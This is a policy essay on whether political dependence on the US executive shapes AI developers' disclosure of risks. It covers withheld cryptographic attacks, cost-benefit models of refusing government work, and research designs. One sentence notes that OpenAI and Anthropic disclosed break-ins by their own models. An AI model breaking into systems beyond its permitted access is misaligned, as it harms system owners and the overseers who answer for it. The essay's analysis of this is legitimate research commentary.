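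The argument for secrecy is strong. A software company can often repair a faulty program in days, but a weakness in the mathematics behind a cryptographic standard affects every system that uses it, and replacing them all takes years. Anyone who learned the attack method could use it against systems that had not yet been replaced. Defenders don't need the method because they can already switch to the government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward their own switch to these standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

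Anthropic does publish some such findings. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use. The company withheld only the findings that were dangerous to publish, as a careful developer would under any government.

There is a precedent from the 1970s, when IBM researchers designing the cipher DES discovered a powerful new way to attack ciphers. They strengthened DES against it and, after talking to the National Security Agency, kept the technique secret. Academic researchers rediscovered it more than a decade later. The secrecy probably protected other systems for a time, but it also kept outsiders from understanding why DES was designed as it was, and many suspected that the agency had planted a weakness.

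The same agency still has the conflicting jobs of protecting American systems and breaking into foreign ones. Until everyone has switched to the new standards, officials who know how to exploit the weaknesses might be able to read messages their senders believe are secure. They could also decide which companies and allies to warn first. Advance knowledge was also worth money, since Bitcoin's price fell sharply that week as investors tried to interpret the warnings. No public evidence shows that anyone in government has misused the discoveries, or even that the companies handed over a working attack, but outsiders have little means of finding out. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private possession of two companies and the officials they consult.

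The public also has to rely on those officials to explain how serious the danger is. On December 2, the National Security Agency described a "significant threat" in its own statement, but its joint statement with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements of December 5 to avoid repeating the confusion. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used the occasion to remind developers of their commitments in the White House Accord. Coordination can prevent panic, but the two companies need the government's goodwill and would find it hard to contradict an official account they thought misleading.

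Cryptographers normally check one another's claims. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. Nobody can do that with an attack whose target is secret. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery is valid, but the agency learned of it from the US government.

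Other checks would not require publishing the method. Independent cryptographers could create a test key and ask the companies to break it confidentially. Congress's intelligence committees, which regularly receive secrets, could ask which agencies have the details and what they may do with them, though the companies' statement doesn't mention Congress. A deadline for publication would also help, since a temporary secret gives the executive less of an advantage than a permanent one. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so others will probably find them before long.

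This kind of withholding was politically easy for the developers, because telling the executive first had few drawbacks and won them public support from the White House. Anthropic took part while the Pentagon still classed it as a supply-chain risk.

### When refusal stops paying

A developer that refuses a dangerous use pays for it, and may prevent nothing if a rival agrees to supply the same thing. Let K be the cost of refusing, H the harm the use would do, and r the chance that a rival supplies the capability anyway. A developer that cares about harm to others as much as about its own losses should refuse when

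(1 − r)H > K

Refusal therefore stops paying when r rises above 1 − K/H.

If supplying a dangerous capability would cause $10 billion of harm and refusing would cost the developer $2 billion, refusing is worthwhile as long as the chance that a rival steps in is below 80 percent. The harm figure is hypothetical, and the cost is roughly in line with Anthropic's estimate of how much revenue it could lose under the full blacklist. If the chance is 50 percent, refusing prevents $5 billion of expected harm. At 90 percent it prevents only $1 billion, and the developer would do better to accept the contract and negotiate for safeguards.

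If the government can only stop buying, the developer loses a $200 million contract, a tenth of the cost above, and refusing is the better choice until the chance of a rival stepping in reaches 98 percent. Whether the government rejects a supplier or punishes it, a distinction Lin draws, could therefore affect a developer's decision as much as the number of its competitors. A personalist executive who can add penalties from outside the contract makes refusal irrational for developers that would otherwise have accepted losing a customer.

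Refusal can increase the harm if the rival's model is less reliable. Suppose the more careful developer's model would do $10 billion of harm and the rival's would do $12 billion. If there is a 90 percent chance that the rival supplies its model after a refusal, the expected harm of refusing is $10.8 billion. This is a serious argument for a deal like OpenAI's, but every developer can make it, and they can't all be the most careful. If they all accept it, the government can buy from whichever asks for the fewest limits.

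Developers can change the result by refusing together. Suppose four developers could supply the capability and one is deciding whether to refuse. Each of its three rivals has an independent 50 percent chance of supplying the capability unless that rival has firmly promised to refuse. The table shows what the first developer achieves by refusing, in billions of dollars.

| Rivals that have promised to refuse | Chance that another rival supplies it | Expected harm prevented | Developer's own cost | Net result |
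|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.25 | 2 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.5 | 2 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| 3 | 0% | 10 | 2 | +8 |

The developer does better to supply the capability if it acts alone, but one credible promise from a rival to refuse reverses that. If all four developers refuse, they together spend $8 billion to prevent $10 billion of harm. If only three refuse, they spend $6 billion to prevent an expected $5 billion of harm, so a nearly complete alliance can cost more than the harm it prevents.

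The executive needs only one supplier, and can offer the last developer yet to refuse whatever the others gave up by refusing. Each developer is less willing to refuse if it fears that another will accept, as the employees' open letter in February warned. Joint refusal also fails if the companies care much less about the public than about themselves. Suppose supplying a capability would do $10 billion of harm to others, and refusing would cost a developer $2 billion. A developer that counts only a tenth of that harm values preventing it at $1 billion, so it won't refuse even if every rival has promised to.

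However, joint refusal might also reduce the harm to each developer, because an executive who blacklisted all the leading developers would cut the government off from their best models. A developer with few rivals has some power over an executive who wants its product. In April, Anthropic had a model that no competitor had yet matched, and officials began looking for ways around their own ban within weeks of imposing it.

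When a developer withholds a model from the public, how soon a rival catches up matters more than whether one ever does. If releasing a model like Mythos would cause $1 billion of harm a month for ten months, and a rival releases an equivalent after one month, withholding the model prevents only $1 billion of harm by itself. It prevents $5.5 billion if software makers use that month to repair enough flaws to halve the harm in the other nine. By this reasoning, Project Glasswing made sense even though OpenAI caught up in about a month.

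An explicit agreement among AI developers to refuse the government would be legally risky. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers in Washington had broken antitrust law by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. AI developers would likewise be competitors agreeing not to sell, although their aim would be to prevent harm rather than to raise their fees. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, also helps lead the White House task force. Developers could more safely publish the same limits independently.

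Congress could avoid the problem by prohibiting the uses themselves. If a statute barred agencies from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, no developer would have to refuse the work, and the executive could not lawfully get it from a rival. The Pentagon could also accept such a limit without giving a supplier a veto, because elected legislators would have set it.

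## Whether evidence from other firms applies to AI developers

Hardly anyone has measured how fear of a government affects AI developers, so most claims about it borrow from studies of banks, oil companies, factories and news sites. Written out in full, the borrowed argument has five premises:

1. The head of government is personalist to a relevant degree.
2. AI developers depend on that person.
3. Dependence of this kind changes what firms say and do.
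4. Information about safety is among the information affected.
5. Nothing about AI developers or their country cancels the effect.

If all five premises are true, dependence on the executive changes what developers disclose about risk, which rules they follow and how they treat staff who object. But the premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. For example, if each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8⁵).

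### Whether the president has to be personalist

Scholars dispute whether the US presidency is personalist, and nobody has published a personalism score for Trump's second term. If they conclude that it isn't, the argument seems to fail.

The argument can still hold with the weaker premise that officials can seriously harm a developer with little review, as the export controls of June 2026 showed, even if courts and legislators constrain the president in most other matters. But this premise makes evidence about personalist rulers less relevant, and it would apply equally to any later president who kept the same powers.

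### Several officials instead of one

Power over AI developers is spread among officials who disagree, so a developer that can appeal to several of them depends less on any one. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described influence moving from two departing advisers to a larger group, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Bessent was clashing with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly disdained Anthropic, but Wiles took Bessent's concerns about Mythos seriously, which helped reopen communication with the company.

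A developer that depends on more officials also has more people it might offend. If each of four officials independently has a 5 percent chance of imposing a serious penalty in a given year, the developer faces a 19 percent chance of at least one penalty. A sympathetic official in one department can't always reverse another department's penalty. Commerce let Anthropic sell Fable again, for example, while the Pentagon's ban remained. Developers depend on the executive branch in a different way from the Indonesian companies whose shares fell on rumours about one man's health.

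### What it takes to isolate personalism

Most studies of firms do not measure personalism. Durnev and Guriev measured how predatory governments were, Fisman and Wang measured ties to city officials, and Piotroski and colleagues studied the careers of provincial leaders. Fisman measured closeness to a single ruler but did not compare that ruler with one who answered to a committee. The effects these studies found may therefore come from corruption, dictatorship or weak courts.

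Research on economic growth shows how to separate these causes. Blattman and colleagues compared countries from 1960 to 2010 using an equation that, in simplified form, is

income = a × A + p × P + controls

A is 1 for autocracies and 0 for democracies, while P is 1 only for personalist autocracies. An autocracy run by a party or a junta differs from a democracy by a, and a personalist one differs by a + p, so p measures what personalism adds. The controls include the country's income in each of the previous four years, because economic trouble often precedes a change of regime.

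Under one common classification, a move from democracy to autocracy lowered a country's income per person by about 0.6 percent in the first year. When the researchers added a measure of how far the ruler had consolidated power, the estimated effect of autocracy itself was 0.03 percent, indistinguishable from zero, and the estimated effect of personalist rule was −0.99 percent. The loss was confined to personalist regimes. To check that the measure wasn't simply picking out the harshest dictatorships, they also separated full autocracies from those that combine autocracy with elements of democracy, and the pattern held.

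However, only two of their six measures of personalism produced a clear penalty. The yearly score that Geddes, Wright and Frantz built from their eight indicators did not. The measures of personalism correlate only weakly with one another (0.12 to 0.46), whereas measures of autocracy correlate strongly (0.73 to 0.92). Researchers who tried all six and reported only the best one could therefore reach very different conclusions. But *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, which uses data going back to 1789, also finds that single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist ones.

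*Personalism and the economy*, a preliminary draft by Bizzarro, also covers democracies. Bizzarro scored 1,302 leaders by how they reached office, what kind of party they belonged to and whom they put in their cabinets. He identified 57 occasions between 1967 and 2015 when a personalist leader replaced one who was not. He matched each country with others that had had the same sequence of personalist and non-personalist leaders over the previous five years, gave more weight to those with similar economies and institutions, and compared how growth changed. In democracies, personalist leaders made no difference to growth. In autocracies, they raised it by up to 4 percentage points by the fifth year, the opposite of what Blattman and colleagues found.

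Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump’s personalist rule* applies the growth penalty to the United States. That is doubtful, because P in the equation can equal 1 only in an autocracy, and the one study that includes democracies found no effect in them. But growth is a crude measure for this purpose, since a national economy could grow normally while a handful of companies stopped telling officials about faults.

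To isolate the effect of personalism, a study would have to compare firms exposed to the government with sheltered firms, both under a personalist ruler and under an equally corrupt and undemocratic government run by a committee. Suppose that under the ruler, exposed firms disclose 30 percent of their faults and sheltered firms disclose 50 percent. Under the committee, exposed firms disclose 40 percent and sheltered firms disclose 50 percent. Exposure then lowers disclosure by 20 points under the ruler and 10 under the committee, so personalism accounts for the extra 10. None of the studies of firms makes both comparisons. They are good evidence that exposure to officials' discretion changes what firms do, but it's an open question whether the effect is larger when one person holds that discretion.

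### Whether safety information is political

President Trump's attitude to AI risk is not enough to silence developers, as Anthropic's October prospectus for investors shows. Basu (2026) writes in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Trump has shown "zero interest in hand-wringing about dystopian risks". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) describes an exceptionally long list of dangers in the prospectus. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

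Anthropic also told investors that its safety positions could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the company had no plans to change its behaviour. Anthropic did not name Trump or his administration in the prospectus.

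In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Yet the same filing was very frank about political retaliation. A wish to look like a normal company to investors, combined with the legal duty to disclose important risks, explains both. Fear of Trump would explain why Anthropic played down the danger, but not why it was so frank about retaliation.

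The premise is more plausible for news of specific faults, because officials can respond by restricting a particular model. Even then, the news is politically dangerous only if someone in power wants to restrict the model or embarrass its developer.

### A government that needs its developers

Unlike the Russian news sites that turned down political advertisements, frontier developers have something their government badly wants. Only a few companies can build the best models, and the US government wants those models for its soldiers, intelligence agencies and cyber defenders. A threat to ban a supplier is less believable if the ban would also hurt the government.

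How much this protects a developer depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose the government values the best model at 100, the second best at 97 and the third at 90. If it bans the best, it loses 3, but if all three developers refuse to sell, it loses 100. The industry therefore has great bargaining power, but each company's share is limited to its lead over the next one. Officials worked around their own ban on Anthropic in the spring of 2026, when no other model matched the company's Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had announced that it "will no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

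Cash helps a developer withstand some loss of revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, more than 600 times the maximum value of its main Pentagon agreement. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it could not last long without sales of its main models.

Developers also influence policy. Three of them edited the government's draft testing framework, and Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House Accord. According to Quartz, the industry planned to spend at least $265 million on the midterm elections through super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. Alberto (2026) argues in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* that Anthropic used its warnings about Mythos to obtain an executive order resembling its own safety practices. If so, a developer has reason to advertise a dangerous capability. But within days of the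 article's publication in early June, officials used the same kind of danger to justify taking Anthropic's models off the market.

Influence may also make a company less open. Hung, Kim and Li found that politically connected firms told investors less because they were better protected. A developer that can settle a problem by calling the White House has less need to persuade the public that its model is safe. So although bargaining power weakens the argument that developers act out of fear, it doesn't imply that they will disclose more.

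### Courts, states and a new Congress

Courts and states already limit what Trump can do to developers, as the San Francisco ruling for Anthropic and California's disclosure law show. He also has limited time, since his term ends in January 2029. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They can now investigate the administration, bargain over its spending and block its nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

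Companies began preparing for Democratic gains months before the election. *After a year of Trump's Washington* (2026), a Politico report from March, described businesses preparing for Democratic investigations while still working with the White House. On June 3, the day after Trump signed his order on testing, OpenAI's Sam Altman visited the Democratic leader in the House to promote a plan for federal oversight, Semafor reported. In early October, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) found industry leaders bracing for a Democratic Congress, despite their warm welcome at the White House. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp shifts as Democrats gain power* (Radauskas, 2026) reported that Karp, who runs the data-analysis company, recast his politics and courted Democrats after the election. Palantir doesn't build frontier models, and lobbying both parties is ordinary business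 in Washington. Still, a company that hedges like this evidently does not expect one person's favour to decide everything.

Hedging should affect disclosure mainly by making concealment riskier. If congressional subpoenas raise the chance that someone exposes a hidden fault from 20 to 40 percent, then by the earlier formula, the smallest penalty for concealment that makes honesty worthwhile falls from 4 to 1.5 times the penalty for the fault.

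WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to ensure that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The firm also expects lawmakers to ask about companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to Trump's White House ballroom. A developer now risks more if what it tells officials in private differs from what it tells California. But a company that expects a subpoena may write less down, and one that wants to please both parties may avoid saying anything that either could use against it.

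A shorter political horizon reduces the effect of dependence but doesn't eliminate it, because the new majority can't do much to stop an angry official. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of both houses. By WilmerHale's count, the Democrats hold 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, so they would need 34 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators. Congress can summon Lutnick to explain an export control, but the product may stay off the market in the meantime.

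### Competition, listings and lawsuits

A developer may say little about its models because of competitors, investors or juries rather than the president. In 2026 all three gave developers strong reasons for silence. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that Anthropic's lead over its rivals could be fleeting, and that three American companies might list that year at more than $1 trillion each, which had never happened before. Anthropic announced its own listing plans in two short paragraphs, under a securities rule that limits such notices to a few basic facts. Companies also know that a candid report about a fault can become evidence against them in court.

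The explanations make different predictions about what happens when circumstances change.

| Change or comparison | Fear of the executive | Competition | Planned listing | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials threaten one developer | Exposed developers say less than sheltered ones | No change | No change | Little change |
| A developer's shares begin trading | No change | No change | It speaks more freely | More caution, since shareholders can sue |
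| Confidential reports to American and British officials | The American report is later or vaguer | Equally full | Equally full | Equally cautious |
| A new president takes office | Developers say more about similar faults | No change | No change | No change |

Comparing more and less exposed developers can mislead because officials don't choose their targets at random. They may have been harsher on Anthropic because it was outspoken. A simple comparison would then suggest that exposure makes companies speak out, even if it doesn't. Comparing prospectuses raises a similar problem. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's warning with SpaceX's emphasis on strong relationships. The difference may reflect the two companies' standing with Trump, or only that SpaceX launches rockets for the government.

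Comparing the same developers before and after a threat removes fixed differences between them. Suppose exposed developers took an average of 10 days to publish a fault before a threat and 25 days afterwards, while sheltered ones went from 12 days to 18. The exposed developers slowed by 15 days and the sheltered ones by 6, perhaps because models had become more complicated, so the estimated effect of the threat is the 9-day difference. The summer of 2026 was a bad time for this comparison because, within two months of the export controls, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own models, which changed what every developer had to report.

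The most informative comparison is between what one developer tells different governments about the same fault, because its competitors, investors and lawyers are the same in both cases. If the developer reports a test result to Britain's AI Security Institute in June and to the US government in August, pressure from them can't easily explain the delay. Differences in legal duties or in how well each government keeps secrets still might, so researchers would have to compare reports made on similar terms.

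### The data a study would need

Researchers can already collect system cards, successive versions of safety frameworks, incident posts and prospectuses, all of which carry dates. But they can't see how many faults a company knew about and didn't disclose. Without that number, a developer that had only two incidents and published both looks less open than one that had twenty and published five.

Confidential reports to California and the European Union would supply some of the missing evidence, but researchers will see at most summaries of them. Evaluators who work inside developers are in a better position to collect it. METR, for example, could log when a developer discovered each fault, when it told each government and the public, and what it asked METR to cut. Developers would have to agree to let researchers use these logs, perhaps after several years.

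SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion from investors in June 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), so researchers could repeat Fisman's test by tracking its share price when relations between Elon Musk and Trump change. The price changes would mostly reflect SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, and they would measure how much the company depends on Trump, but not what it hides because of that dependence.

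There are also very few frontier developers. Suppose three out of six are exposed, and after a threat those three become quieter than all the others. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so chance would produce this result one time in 20, and no other ranking of the six could give stronger evidence. A credible study would therefore have to cover several threats aimed at different companies, and ideally a change of president. The researchers should also decide in advance which companies count as exposed and which events count as threats, because choosing afterwards would let them support almost any conclusion.

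### How well the inference holds for each behaviour

The inference is strongest for self-censorship, in the sense of holding back criticism of the government. Competitors, investors and juries give a company little reason to avoid asking the White House for clear rules. The Russian study of advertising was a randomised experiment, and people close to AI companies described the fear themselves. On the other side, *Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation felt across broader AI industry* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's competitors were filing briefs in support of its lawsuit. But that was three months before officials showed that they could take a model off the market.

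The largest body of evidence from other firms is about hiding bad news, and includes studies of share prices in China and company accounts from 49 countries. But those studies concern profits and losses rather than dangerous products, and every rival explanation predicts silence about faults too. Developers have also voluntarily disclosed some very embarrassing incidents.

The incentive for selective compliance is clear, but the evidence from other firms applies less well here. The Chinese research on worker deaths links political ties to physical harm more directly than any other study, but it concerns protection by local officials, which is quite different from fear of a president. Nobody has yet found an AI developer neglecting a legal duty in order to please the White House.

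The evidence is weakest for suppression of dissent. Russian employers pressed their workers to vote, which is very different from silencing an engineer who has found a fault, and the evidence about Oleg Tinkov's bank rests largely on his own account. OpenAI was already using restrictive contracts in 2024, presumably for commercial reasons, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether political pressure had made developers harsher towards dissenters.
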